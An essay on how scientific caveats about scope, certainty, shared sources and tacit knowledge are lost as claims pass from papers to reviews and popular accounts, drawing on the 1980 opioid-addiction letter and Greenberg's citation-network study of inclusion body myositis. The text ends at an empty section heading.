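# How scientific fields turn deliberation into consensus, and which caveats are lost

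## How a scientific argument becomes a settled fact

A scientific consensus is a conclusion that a field treats as settled enough to build on without arguing for it again, such as the conclusion that smoking causes lung cancer. The field reaches a consensus through deliberation, the whole exchange of evidence, objections and judgments. A deliberation can span hundreds of papers, along with conference talks, referees' reports and unrecorded conversations, and hardly anyone who relies on the conclusion reads all of that. Doctors, students, officials and scientists in neighboring fields work from a summary, which is any shorter text that states the conclusion. It may be a one-line citation in another paper, a review article, a textbook chapter or a committee's report.

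Anyone who writes a summary has to leave things out, including some caveats. A caveat is any part of the reasoning that limits a conclusion, such as how certain it is, where it applies, what evidence supports it, what it assumes, or who disputes it. "In one small trial, the drug lowered blood pressure in men under fifty" contains at least two caveats, and both are lost when the sentence is shortened to "The drug lowers blood pressure." The shorter sentence is easier to remember and may well be true, but a doctor who knows only that sentence might prescribe the drug to an eighty-year-old woman, even though the evidence comes from men under fifty.

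### Fleck's four kinds of scientific writing

Ludwik Fleck, a Polish-Jewish microbiologist who ran medical laboratories in Lwów, described this hardening of claims in his 1935 book *Genesis and Development of a Scientific Fact*. His main case was the Wassermann reaction, a blood test for syphilis. Fleck thought that knowledge belongs to groups, each with specialists at the center and a much wider circle of people around them who take the specialists' word. He distinguished four kinds of scientific writing by who writes for whom: the journal paper, the handbook (or "vademecum"), the textbook and the popular book.

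In journals, researchers working on a problem write cautiously for one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwik Fleck* gives "it seems that" and "as we tried to prove" as typical phrases. Both leave room for error, and the second also reminds readers that people tried something and may have failed. Specialists with a broader view then compile a handbook. They go through the journal papers, which disagree in places, pick the results they find most useful and fit them into an orderly system. Readers of the handbook seldom see the results the specialists left out.

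Textbook authors then write for newcomers, who have to learn the system before they can question it. At this step, in Fleck's words, "the subjective judgment of an author" becomes "a proven fact", which teachers teach and researchers build on. Finally, popular authors write for people who cannot check their claims. They leave out the complications that specialists meet every day and replace the journal author's "it seems that" with "it is a fact that" or "as science has proven".

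Fleck thought that the public's certainty also makes specialists more certain. Future scientists usually first learn about a subject from popular books, and they bring that version with them into the field. Specialists also hear the public repeat their own opinion and take the repetition as confirmation. Some caveats are lost before a claim leaves the journals. Early reports of a new phenomenon are full of comparisons with familiar things and warnings that the comparisons sometimes fail. Once specialists are used to seeing the phenomenon, they stop comparing and simply report that they observed it. The people involved may not notice the change. Fleck compared August Wassermann's early papers with what Wassermann remembered fifteen years later, and found that Wassermann remembered meandering research as a straight path to a goal.

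Fleck drew a much stronger conclusion, that facts are creations of the group that holds them. One can accept his description of the writing without accepting this conclusion, since an author may drop "it seems that" because the evidence now supports the claim. His historical evidence was also thin. It came largely from one disease, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Eva Hedfors has since questioned his competence as a historian of medicine. He named the stages a claim passes through but did not count anything, and judging how far a given claim has moved through them requires some way of comparing sentences.

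### A scale for sentences

In the mid-1970s the French philosopher Bruno Latour spent two years observing Roger Guillemin's laboratory at the Salk Institute, which studied the hormones through which the brain controls the pituitary gland. In *Laboratory Life*, Latour and Woolgar (1979) sorted what the group wrote between 1970 and 1976 by its intended readers. Highly specialized articles for a few insiders made up 55 percent, reviews for colleagues in the specialty 13 percent, writing for scientists and students outside the specialty 27 percent, and writing for lay readers and practicing physicians 5 percent. Members of the laboratory thought only the insider articles and the specialty reviews contained new information. These categories look much like Fleck's layers, except that one group was writing in all of them.

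Latour could not follow the chemistry in the papers, so he looked at the grammar. Many sentences had a core of the form "A has a certain relationship with B", surrounded by words about who had claimed it, when, and on what evidence. Latour and Woolgar called these surrounding words modalities and used them to sort statements into a scale of five types. The table shows versions of one claim along that scale. The claim concerns the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, and TSH, the pituitary hormone that stimulates the thyroid. The type 1 sentence is adapted from an example in *Laboratory Life*; the rest are made up to match.

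| Type | Where it is common | The claim at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1, conjecture | Ends of papers, private talk | "Peter has suggested that in goldfish the hypothalamus inhibits the secretion of TSH." |
| 2, claim with a comment on the evidence | Working papers and drafts | "There is some evidence that in goldfish the hypothalamus inhibits the secretion of TSH, but few experiments bear on the point." |
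| 3, claim with a source attached | Review articles | "In goldfish the hypothalamus inhibits the secretion of TSH, as several laboratories have reported." |
| 4, bare claim | Textbooks | "In goldfish the hypothalamus inhibits the secretion of TSH." |
| 5, unstated | Everywhere | Nobody writes the sentence. A researcher plans an experiment that makes sense only if it is true. |

Scientists spell out type 5 statements mostly when an outsider asks. Latour heard one scientist mention a "grid test" on rats in passing. When a colleague from another field asked what that was, the scientist stopped, taken aback, and explained it in the tone of a teacher reading from a textbook.

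The scientists wanted colleagues to drop every qualification from their claims and use them as established facts. Latour and Woolgar traced this process for one of the laboratory's papers, on whether a synthetic hormone had the same effect in rats as the natural one. Between 1974 and 1977 it drew 62 citations from 53 papers. Thirty-one of them used the conclusion as a fact in an introduction. Four presented new data that confirmed it, and one raised doubts. The claim therefore became established mostly through researchers who had not tested it. This is not in itself a fault, because they had other questions to answer and needed existing results to build on.

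Statements can also become less settled. In one exchange, a scientist described an assay, and a colleague objected that it might simply be measuring melatonin. The objection turned a type 5 assumption, which nobody had thought needed stating, into an open question.

Latour and Woolgar themselves pointed out that the scale has a weakness, since the form of a sentence does not determine how certain its claim is. Depending on the context, adding a reference can weaken a claim by reminding readers that a particular person made it, or strengthen it by supporting what would otherwise be a bare assertion.

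The words "in goldfish" appear in each of the first four rows of the table. They are part of the claim, not a sign of how well established it is. An author in a hurry can drop them as easily as "Peter has suggested", leaving "the hypothalamus inhibits the secretion of TSH". That reads like any other textbook sentence, but it is badly misleading for mammals, in which the hypothalamus releases a hormone that stimulates TSH secretion. Guillemin's group had become known for working out that hormone's structure. A phrase that specifies for whom, where or under what conditions a result was found is a scope qualifier. The best-known case of a lost caveat in modern medicine resulted mainly from dropping two such qualifiers.

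### Five sentences about addiction

In the 1970s many doctors hesitated to prescribe narcotics for pain because they feared patients would become addicted. Hershel Jick, a doctor at Boston University, had built a database of hospital records, and he used it to check how often that happened in hospitals. Jane Porter, a graduate student, helped with the calculations. On January 10, 1980, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published their answer as a letter to the editor titled *Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics*.

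"Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics," a letter by Porter and Jick, is five sentences long. They had files on 39,946 hospitalized medical patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. Among patients with no history of addiction, they found four "reasonably well documented" cases of addiction, or about one for every 3,000 patients who received the drugs. They considered only one of the four cases major. They concluded that addiction was rare in medical patients with no history of it, despite wide use of narcotics in hospitals.

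Porter and Jick reported their count fairly carefully. But "at least one" narcotic preparation could mean a single dose, and they gave neither the doses nor the length of treatment. Jick said in 2003 that the study had not followed patients after they left the hospital. The count therefore has almost no bearing on what happens to someone who takes opioids at home for months.

The first caveats are lost in the letter's title, which mentions neither hospitals nor the patients' history. The title makes a claim about a whole category without giving a quantity. Anyone who saw the letter only in another paper's reference list would have read nothing else of it. David Juurlink, a Toronto physician who later led a study of the letter's influence, attributed much of that influence to the title and the journal.

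Later papers went further. CBS News quoted two that cited the letter. One said that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction". It kept the restriction to patients without such a history, but dropped the restriction to hospital patients and changed "rare" to no risk at all. The other referred to "studies suggesting that addiction rarely evolves in the setting of painful conditions". It kept a hedge, "suggesting", but dropped both restrictions and turned one short letter into "studies". A reader who judged the two by tone would trust the second, though only the second extends the finding to people with a history of addiction.

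Outside the journals, the letter's reputation grew. A 1990 article in *Scientific American* called it an "extensive study", and in 2001 *Time* called it a "landmark study". Purdue Pharma, the maker of the long-acting opioid OxyContin, trained its sales representatives to tell doctors that fewer than one percent of patients became addicted, citing the letter as a source. Few doctors could easily check the claim against the letter. Mark Sullivan, a pain specialist quoted in BuzzFeed News' *How 2 Science Papers From The ‘80s Helped Spark The Opioid Crisis*, blamed the journal's prestige and the difficulty of finding the letter. Until the journal put its full archive online in 2010, a skeptical reader had to find the printed issue in a library.

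In *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (2017), Leung, Macdonald and others in Juurlink's group collected every citation of the letter they could identify up to March 30, 2017. Two reviewers independently classified how each citing paper had portrayed the letter. For comparison, the group looked up the other stand-alone letters in the same issue of the journal and in the four issues on either side.

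Leung and colleagues found 608 citations of the letter, compared with a median of 11 citations for the 11 comparison letters. Of the 608 citing papers, 439 (72.2 percent) cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (80.8 percent) did not mention that the patients had been in the hospital. At least 322 papers, more than half of the total, must therefore have done both. Leung and colleagues did not report how many papers omitted the other qualifier, that the patients had no history of addiction.

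It is harder to say how much damage this did. Leung and colleagues wrote that they believed the citations had contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing prescribers' fears, and they noted a sizable increase in citations after OxyContin came on the market in 1995. The timing is consistent with the letter persuading doctors, but also with marketers looking for something to cite. In 2007 the drug's manufacturer and three of its executives pleaded guilty to federal charges that they had misled regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction. In a July 2017 editorial in the *BMJ*, Becker called the episode a blunder and wrote that faulty reasoning and cognitive bias had "undoubtedly contributed" to the crisis. The citation counts show what authors wrote, but cannot separate the letter's effect on prescribing from that of the sales force.

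By 2017 the journal had attached an editor's note to the letter, so that a reader who looks it up now finds a warning about how others have used it. Reporters and bloggers who retold the story went on making the same sort of mistake, of a kind common enough in science that researchers have measured its rate:

- The Christian Science Monitor's *The opioid epidemic may have started with a doctor's letter* had nearly 40,000 patients receiving the drugs, which makes the risk look more than three times smaller than the one Porter and Jick reported.
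- Rutgers' *The Four-Sentence Letter Behind the Rise of Oxycontin* gave two cases of addiction instead of four, and lost a sentence from the letter in its own title.
- Business Insider's *This one-paragraph letter may have launched the opioid epidemic* printed what looks like the full text, except that the four addicted patients now "had a history of addiction". The word "no" had fallen out.

These slips probably hurt no one. Omitting "hospitalized" might have been just as harmless if the papers that left it out had been about hospital patients. Whatever harm it did arose because readers were making decisions about people at home with chronic pain, whom the word would have excluded. Nobody misses most of what a field leaves out of its summaries. Which omissions matter, then, and where do they occur between the journal paper and the popular account?

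## What a caveat is, and when leaving it out is a loss

The papers that misused Porter and Jick's letter dropped caveats about scope. A summary can also lose caveats about how certain a claim is, whether its sources are independent, what its method assumes, who disputes it, and what the people who did the work know but never wrote down. A writer can keep one of these six kinds and lose another. For instance, the phrase "studies suggesting that addiction rarely evolves" is hedged but doesn't say which patients it applies to.

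### Certainty

A hedge is a word such as "may" or "suggests" that lowers the certainty a sentence expresses. *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness* (Hyland, 2005) quotes biologists who used three hedges in one sentence, writing that it "seems likely that these genes may contribute to" a mechanism for dividing up chromosomes. The linguist Ken Hyland counted about 85 hedges per paper, or 14.6 per 1,000 words, in 56 research articles from eight disciplines. The rate ranged from 8.2 in electrical engineering to 20.0 in marketing.

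Dropping a hedge is not always a loss, because authors hedge for different reasons. Sometimes they hedge to state exactly how far the evidence goes, writing "X may cause Y" because nobody has shown that it does. They also hedge to protect their reputations in case they are wrong, and out of politeness to colleagues who expect to judge the claim for themselves. A hedge that is only polite has no bearing on the evidence. Hyland thought it often impossible to attribute a hedge to a single motive, so someone shortening another author's sentence may not know whether "may" reflects the evidence or is only polite.

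Linguists also count words like "approximately" and "sort of" as hedges. *Intuition-Talk*, a paper on philosophers' use of the word "intuitively", separates "shields", which concern how well supported a claim is, from "approximators", which change the claim's content. Only shields bear on certainty, since an approximator, like a scope qualifier, produces a different claim.

### Scope

An author can drop a scope qualifier without sounding more confident, usually by writing a generic. A generic is a statement about a category that doesn't specify how many of its members it covers, such as "statins reduce heart attacks". "Ravens are black" means that all of them are, but people also accept "mosquitoes carry malaria", although fewer than one mosquito in ten does. A doctor can't tell from the sentence about statins alone whether it applies to all patients or only a small share of them.

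Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee (2024), in *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, reviewed all 533 prospective studies (those that follow patients forward in time) published in four leading medical journals from January 2022 to May 2023. In 246 of them (46.2 percent), the researchers used generics to describe their own results. The share was 11.8 percent in *JAMA*, 38.6 percent in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, 68.5 percent in the *BMJ* and 76.6 percent in the *Lancet*. Editors may account for part of the difference, since *JAMA* tells authors to avoid overgeneralization, while the *Lancet* asks them for a "general interpretation" of their results.

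Broad samples would make broad claims less worrying, but Peters and colleagues found no evidence that papers with generics had larger samples or covered more countries. In 335 papers the researchers acknowledged limits on how far their results generalized, yet just over half of those papers also made a broad claim elsewhere in the text without the caveat. In *Generalization bias in science*, Peters, Krauss and Braganza suggest this happens because scientists generalize automatically, often without intending to.

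The 2024 review also covered 143 short *NEJM Journal Watch* summaries written for practicing doctors. Generics appeared in 48.3 percent of them, about the same share as in the papers. The summaries did not noticeably add to the loss of scope, because many of the papers had already left it out.

The review probably overstates the problem by judging scope on nationality alone. It counted a claim about "patients with heart failure" as broad if the claim did not name the country, even though many treatments work much the same everywhere. But some treatments' effects differ between populations. Clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots, is less effective in Pacific Islanders, and the cancer drug fluorouracil is toxic more often in Black patients than in white patients.

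How much a generic misleads also depends on who reads it. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, recruited 192 laypeople, none with more than an undergraduate degree, and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. They also ran 50 chats each with two AI language models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They took 18 one-sentence conclusions from recent papers and wrote three versions of each, one as a generic, one in the past tense, and one with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests that"). Everyone saw all 18 conclusions, six in each form, so different people rated the same finding in different wordings. Everyone used five-point scales to rate how broadly each conclusion applied (from "only to the people studied" to "all people"), how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share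 it or use it.

The table gives each group's ratings of the generics, in points above or below the laypeople's.

| Group | How broadly it applies | Credibility | Likely use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

Lay readers thus interpret a psychologist's generic more broadly than other psychologists do, by about a third of a point, and both models rated it as broader still. That matters if models write the summaries. When asked how to report a statistically significant, medium-sized finding, 64 percent of the people who made a choice preferred "this study suggests" and 6 percent preferred the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 52 percent of its chats, and DeepSeek did so in 4 percent.

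Switching to the past tense helps only partly. It lowered breadth ratings by 0.36 points across all groups, but laypeople still read past-tense conclusions much more broadly than the experts did. Hedged versions scored 0.30 points lower than generics, so readers seem to take "might" partly as a limit on which people a finding covers, although the word only expresses uncertainty.

### Shared sources, assumptions and dissent

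Several papers can agree because they all draw on the same data. *How publish-or-perish culture drives evidence fragmentation in oncology* describes a case in which researchers covertly published the same results more than once. The duplicates inflated a treatment's apparent benefit by 23 percent in a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. The inflation is often smaller. *Duplicate publication of articles used in meta-analysis in Korea* reports duplicates in 6.9 percent of meta-analyses by Korean authors. Only two of these had enough data to recalculate the result without the duplicates. Removing them lowered the average effect from 2.14 to 2.01 in one and made no difference in the other.

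Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, requires its reviewers to group reports of the same study so that each study counts once. Most readers don't do this. In the four experiments in *The Illusion of Consensus*, people were as confident in a conclusion when the sources supporting it all relied on one primary source as when they relied on several independent ones.

Researchers also have to make assumptions to get from their data to a conclusion. In their 2026 study of generics, Peters and colleagues treated the five points on each scale as evenly spaced, so that a half-point gap means the same at the bottom of the scale as at the top. They also counted each chat as one participant. But 50 chats with ChatGPT-5 all come from one system, and running more would show more precisely how that system responds, not how other models do. Peters and colleagues disclose both choices. A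 reader who sees only the claim that "AI models find generics more credible than people do" learns of neither, and adding "may" would not help, because the reader still would not know what to doubt.

Dissent differs from uncertainty because both sides may be quite sure of themselves. Yang and Guo (2025), in *"We find that…" changing patterns of epistemic positioning in research writing*, counted hedges in 240 articles from 1960, 1990 and 2020. Hedging fell by 37 to 40 percent between 1960 and 2020 in all four fields they studied: education, history, mechanical engineering and physics. But they also cite earlier work by Hyland and Jiang, who compared articles from 1965 to 2015 and found that hedging had generally risen in biology and electrical engineering. Both counts could be right, since the fields differ. Readers told only that "scientists hedge less than they used to" would not know that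 there were two findings to reconcile.

### What the laser builders had not written down

Some of what a reader needs may never have been written down. In 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory announced the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had made such a laser work above about half an atmosphere, because an electrical discharge in dense gas tends to collapse into an arc. The sociologist Harry Collins studied how the skill of building one reached Britain. For *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), he located seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and interviewed people there and at the five North American laboratories that had helped pass on the technique.

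Several people Collins spoke to had tried to build a laser from written sources alone, including unpublished reports, but none had got one to work. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked there. Another British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, but they gave up when it failed and they could not find out why.

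Some authors withheld details deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove that you have built the thing, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other authors did not know which details mattered. One laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer (how strongly its coils oppose changes in current), which everyone at the time thought insignificant. A visitor noticed it only because of earlier experience with such devices.

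The electrodes caused a different problem. The laboratory that had designed them passed on equations for their shape and gave the impression that builders had to machine them very precisely, which one laboratory found impossible. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminum banister rail. Both lasers worked well. A caveat that the shape could be approximate would have made the job easier, and Collins estimated that its absence had wasted perhaps six months and £2,000.

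Collins concluded that all knowledge, however pure, rests partly on tacit rules that may be impossible to write down even in principle. His study of laser builders supports a weaker claim, that people had not written down enough by the early 1970s. Advice such as "Banister rail will do" is easy to write down. Collins also mentions a later article with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, from which an American laboratory was trying to build a laser. The laboratory's physicists had begun by telephoning the article's authors to check that the tolerances were correct.

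### A test for loss

Every summary leaves out some caveats, so whether an omission is a loss must depend on what the reader is trying to find out. A summary is adequate for a question if a careful reader would answer the question the same way from the summary as from the full record.

Probability makes this exact. Let Q be the unknown answer to the question, R the full record of the deliberation, and S a summary that someone writes from R. Then S is adequate for Q when

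P(Q | S, R) = P(Q | S)

The left side is the probability a reader gives each possible answer after reading both the summary and the record, and the right side is the probability after reading the summary alone. If the two are always equal, a reader who has the summary learns nothing more about the answer from the record. Q is then conditionally independent of R given S, and statisticians call the summary "sufficient".

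Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times and reports 50 heads. If the tosses are independent and the chance of heads never changes, the total is as useful as the full sequence for judging whether the coin is fair. But the total is not enough to judge whether someone swapped the coin halfway through. Fifty heads followed by fifty tails would make a swap very likely, but the total would still be 50 heads.

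The equation is too strict for most purposes. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs the summary to lead to the same decision as the record, not to exactly the same probability. If the record would make the doctor 90 percent sure that the drug works and the summary only 85 percent, the equation does not hold, but the doctor would probably make the same decision. A summary can also fail by being too cautious. Unwarranted hedges could leave the doctor only 40 percent sure, and a patient could miss out on a useful drug as a result.

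Now suppose a second author writes a further summary, T, with only S to work from. Then

P(Q | S, T) = P(Q | S)

so T tells a reader nothing about Q that S did not. To see why, imagine two records, one about hospital patients and the other about people taking opioids at home, which two careless authors have both shortened to "addiction is rare in patients who take narcotics". Whoever summarizes that sentence is looking at the same words in both cases, and no amount of skill will reveal which patients they describe. Information theory has a general form of this result, the data-processing inequality:

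I(Q; T) ≤ I(Q; S) ≤ I(Q; R)

Here the mutual information I(Q; S) is the average amount by which reading S reduces uncertainty about Q. It can stay the same from one summary to the next, but it cannot grow.

The second author could still write "in hospital patients" on a hunch, but that would be an ungrounded qualification, a limitation added to a claim without support in the material the writer was given. It might be right, but the reader would have no more reason to believe it than the writer had. To restore the caveat properly, the author has to go beyond S, either to the record or to another source. Some caveats are missing even from the original paper. Porter and Jick did not give the doses in their letter, so nobody could recover them from it. R has to mean the whole deliberation, including what people said in the laboratory, so a journal paper is already a summary, as the laser builders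 found out.

### Three papers and one dataset

The loss of a caveat is easiest to quantify when the caveat is about shared sources. Suppose a reader initially gives a claim a 20 percent probability of being true, or odds of 1 to 4 in its favor. A paper then reports a result that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the reader should multiply the odds by 3. Two more papers then report results of the same strength.

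If the three papers rest on independent data, the odds become

1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/4

or 6.75 to 1, a probability of about 87 percent. If all three report the same dataset in the same way, the second and third results were bound to match the first whether or not the claim is true. Each of them multiplies the odds by 1, and the calculation is

1/4 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 3/4

or about 43 percent. With two independent datasets among the three papers it would be 9/4, or about 69 percent. Real cases are messier. A second team that analyzes the same data afresh may catch a mistake made by the first, so its agreement is worth something, though much less than a new experiment.

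"Three papers support the claim" is a true summary in all of these cases. Readers who take it at face value will be 87 percent sure of a claim that may warrant only 43 percent confidence. Whether this hurts them depends on how confident they need to be before acting. Someone who would act on anything above 50 percent will act when they should not, while someone who needs only 30 percent, perhaps because the treatment is cheap and safe, will act either way and lose nothing from the missing caveat.

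### Hard cases

The test also works for idealizations, which are not strictly true because they leave out a complication on purpose. What matters is still only whether including the complication would change the reader's answer by enough to matter. Physics students learn that the time a pendulum takes to swing depends only on its length and on gravity, but wider swings take slightly longer. For a pendulum that swings 10 degrees to each side, the textbook formula is wrong by about 0.2 percent. The formula is adequate for someone timing the pendulum with a stopwatch, who wouldn't notice the error, but a clockmaker who used it to set the pendulum's length would end up with a clock that lost nearly three minutes a day. Some philosophers also argue that idealizations explain better than the full truth would, but the test doesn't depend on that argument.

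Under the test, a summary can safely leave out a caveat that every expert knows if its readers supply the caveat themselves. Whether the omission is a loss therefore depends on what the reader already knows as well as on the summary, so the same sentence can be adequate for a cardiologist and inadequate for the cardiologist's patient. The 2026 study of generics could check whether experts do fill in such caveats. If they read a generic as though its restrictions were already attached, writing the restrictions out should hardly affect their ratings.

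The opposite happened. Changing the generic to the past tense lowered psychologists' ratings of how broadly a finding applied by 0.49 points more than it lowered laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' by 0.24 points more. Peters and colleagues take this to mean that experts notice a generic's breadth and distrust it, rather than silently correcting it. The evidence is not conclusive, because participants saw single sentences out of context and nobody asked whether they knew the findings. Experts reading a paper in their own specialty may well fill in more of the missing limits. Experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople in how broadly they read the generics, but only 39 took part, too few to show much.

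The hardest caveats to judge are those that matter only to a later user. Before anyone knew that the transformer's inductance affected the laser, a description without it would have seemed complete to every reader. The word "hospitalized" likewise mattered little until doctors began using the letter to decide about patients at home. An author cannot foresee every question readers will bring to a summary, and so cannot make it adequate for all of them. But the author can cite the source, which lets later readers check the evidence if they follow the citation and the cited paper contains it.

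## How citation turned a hypothesis into a fact: a case from muscle disease

Following citations does not always lead a reader to the evidence. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), Steven Greenberg, a Harvard neurologist who studies inclusion body myositis, traced every citation he could find for one claim about the disease. It slowly weakens older people's muscles, especially those that bend the fingers and straighten the knee, and has no effective treatment.

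The claim was about beta amyloid, a protein fragment that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. In 1991 Jerry Mendell and colleagues reported amyloid, a deposit of misfolded protein, inside patients' muscle fibers. Valerie Askanas and her husband W. King Engel, neurologists at the University of Southern California, then identified beta amyloid as a major part of the deposits. Askanas recalled in the Muscular Dystrophy Association's *Advances in Inclusion-Body Myositis* that many people had doubted Mendell, "but we looked, and indeed it was there."

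This led to the theory that muscle fibers make too much amyloid precursor protein, a larger protein that enzymes cut into beta amyloid, and that the beta amyloid injures the fibers. By 2007, at least 200 articles had described some version of this theory as likely or as established fact.

### Building the network

Greenberg searched PubMed, a biomedical index, for English-language papers up to October 26, 2007 that might link muscle disease with beta amyloid, its precursor protein or the RNA that codes for the precursor. Of the 766 papers he found, 242 discussed whether these molecules are abnormally and specifically present in the muscle fibers of patients with inclusion body myositis. Specificity matters because a molecule that appears in every damaged muscle cannot explain what is peculiar to this disease.

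He copied out each statement on the question and the citations attached to it. Of the 675 citations, he classed 636 as supporting the claim, 18 as neutral and 21 as critical. He also separated the primary data papers, whose authors had looked for the molecules in patients' muscle, from reviews, experiments on animals or cell cultures, and everything else. A colleague, Anthony Amato, checked the extracted text and citations for 17 percent of the papers, including all the primary data papers. In the finished network, each paper is a point and each citation is an arrow to the cited paper.

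Greenberg then calculated each paper's "authority" with a method that the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg had devised for ranking web pages. Every paper has two scores. Its authority score is the sum of the hub scores of the papers that cite it, and its hub score is the sum of the authority scores of the papers it cites. If A is a table with a 1 where the paper in the row cites the paper in the column, and a 0 everywhere else, then

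a = Aᵀh and h = Aa

where a lists the authority scores and h the hub scores. Each score depends on the other, so the computer starts with every hub score at 1 and repeats the two sums, rescaling as it goes, until the papers' relative scores settle.

Suppose three reviews cite only paper S, and one article cites only paper C. In the first round, S scores 3 and C scores 1. Each review then gets a hub score of 3, so S scores 9 in the second round and 27 in the third, while C stays at 1. C has a third as many citations as S, but its share of the authority soon falls almost to zero.

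Kleinberg's sums don't depend on what the papers found or whether the citing author agreed with them. Authority is therefore closer to a measure of attention, though Greenberg took it as a sign of what the community believed. The ten papers with the most authority included four primary data papers, five papers on animal or cell experiments and one review. All ten papers stated that the claim was true.

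### Six papers that hardly anyone cited

Citation bias means citing papers that support a claim far more than papers that weaken it. Greenberg compared the four authoritative primary data papers with six others whose data weakened or contradicted the claim. The four received 94 percent of the 214 citations to the ten papers, or about 50 each, while the other six received about two each.

The four supportive papers were not obviously better. They all came from Askanas and Engel's laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other, so they were weaker evidence than four independent results. None of the papers included a count of affected fibers. Their antibodies also could not reliably distinguish beta amyloid from its precursor. Greenberg's *Inclusion Body Myositis* (2009), a review for neurologists, explains that beta amyloid is a piece of the precursor,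 so an antibody that sticks to beta amyloid may also stick to the whole precursor.

Three of the six critical papers came from independent laboratories, which had examined 35 patients between them. They found no affected fibers in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a biopsy typically contains thousands of fibers. Two more came from Askanas and Engel's own laboratory, whose researchers had found the precursor protein and its RNA in regenerating muscle fibers in every disease they used for comparison. In one of these papers they also reported that immune cells invading the muscle made beta amyloid, the precursor protein and its RNA, so these cells were another possible source of the beta amyloid. By Greenberg's count, they never cited that paper again, though they cited other primary data papers on beta amyloid 104 times. He concluded that the bias was against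 the results, regardless of who had produced them.

The bias also affected later research. In 17 papers, researchers described animals or cell cultures as models of the disease, usually because the animals or cells had been engineered to overproduce the precursor. Of these papers' 32 citations to primary data, 31 went to the four supportive papers. Masashi Kitazawa and colleagues, for instance, justified their engineered mice with a 1993 report of raised precursor RNA in patients. They did not cite a 1994 paper in which the laboratory behind that report found the RNA in other muscle diseases too.

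Such models can then seem to confirm the theory that inspired them. In 2009 Kitazawa's team took mice engineered to make beta amyloid in their muscles and vaccinated them against it. The mice became better at balancing on a rotating rod. Alzforum's *Aβ Immunotherapy*, a news report for Alzheimer's researchers, presented the result as support for the idea that clumps of beta amyloid cause the human muscle disease. The experiment is evidence that beta amyloid can harm muscle, but it is little evidence that it does so in patients.

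### Four reviews in the middle

In citation amplification, a claim gains apparent support through citations to papers that contain no data on it. Greenberg tracked this by counting citation paths, chains in which each paper cites the next. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636. Supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553, compared with 28 paths critical of the claim.

The path counts are less alarming than they seem, because paths also multiply quickly when a claim is sound, and no reader follows hundreds of thousands of them. If a review cites four experiments and ten later papers cite the review, there are 14 citations but 54 paths, because each of the ten papers also reaches each experiment through the review. If ten more papers each cite all of those ten, there are 114 citations and 654 paths.

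Most of the paths passed through a few reviews. One review, from 2001, lay on 63 percent of them, compared with 2 percent for papers that Greenberg picked at random. Four reviews by Askanas and Engel together accounted for 95 percent, compared with 8 percent for four random papers. Greenberg compared these reviews, and a few influential model papers, to a lens that focuses light on one spot, because they cited one another and the supportive data and left out the rest.

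No review mentioned the critical data, so an author who relied on reviews could not learn that three laboratories had looked for the molecules and found almost nothing. Greenberg objected to citing reviews only when they were used to support an experimental result that someone else had reported. Authors can avoid this by citing the experiment itself, though here they would also have had to find the experiments that the reviews left out.

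### Citations that changed the claim

Bias and amplification can occur even if every author describes the cited papers correctly. Greenberg also found citations that altered the meaning of the papers they cited, which he called citation diversion. A 1993 study of five patients found neither beta amyloid nor its precursor in three of them, and only a "few fibres" containing them in the other two. Askanas and Engel cited the study in three reviews as confirming the claim. Over the next ten years, those three citations became part of 7,848 supportive paths, or about 3.6 percent of the total.

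Greenberg admitted that the word "confirmed" was "perhaps open to interpretation". Someone who expected no amyloid in muscle might count two patients out of five as confirmation. But one of the reviews also cited the 1993 paper as evidence that the precursor accumulates in vacuolated fibers, which have abnormal cavities. The researchers had seen such fibers in three patients, and none of the fibers contained the precursor.

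A second change concerned timing. If beta amyloid appears before any other damage, it is more plausibly the cause. In 1992 Askanas, Engel and a colleague wrote that certain deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. In 2006 other authors cited that paper when they stated as fact that the deposits come before the cavities. Greenberg called this citation transmutation, the conversion of a hypothesis into a fact by citation alone. On Latour and Woolgar's scale, the claim had moved from a conjecture to an established statement without new data that might have justified the move.

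In all, 27 papers stated this order of events as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact, with 37 citations in support. Nine of those citations led to papers that did not mention the order. *Micropublications*, a 2014 proposal for recording scientific claims so that computers can trace their support, includes a redrawn map of this citation chain. The earliest papers in the chain, where the supporting data should be, contain none.

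Seven papers cited conference abstracts as if they were full papers, 17 times in total. Greenberg called this back-door invention, because readers would assume that referees had checked the methods and data. One claim that entered the literature this way was that patients' muscle contains more of a longer form, beta amyloid 42, than of the shorter beta amyloid 40. In May 2009, after Greenberg's search had ended, Askanas and Engel's group published a full paper on it, *Amyloid-beta42 is preferentially accumulated in muscle fibers*. The claim may therefore be right, but readers in 2006 had no way to judge it. Greenberg's last category, title invention, covers papers that announce an experimental result in the title but report no such experiment.

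### Taking the bias out

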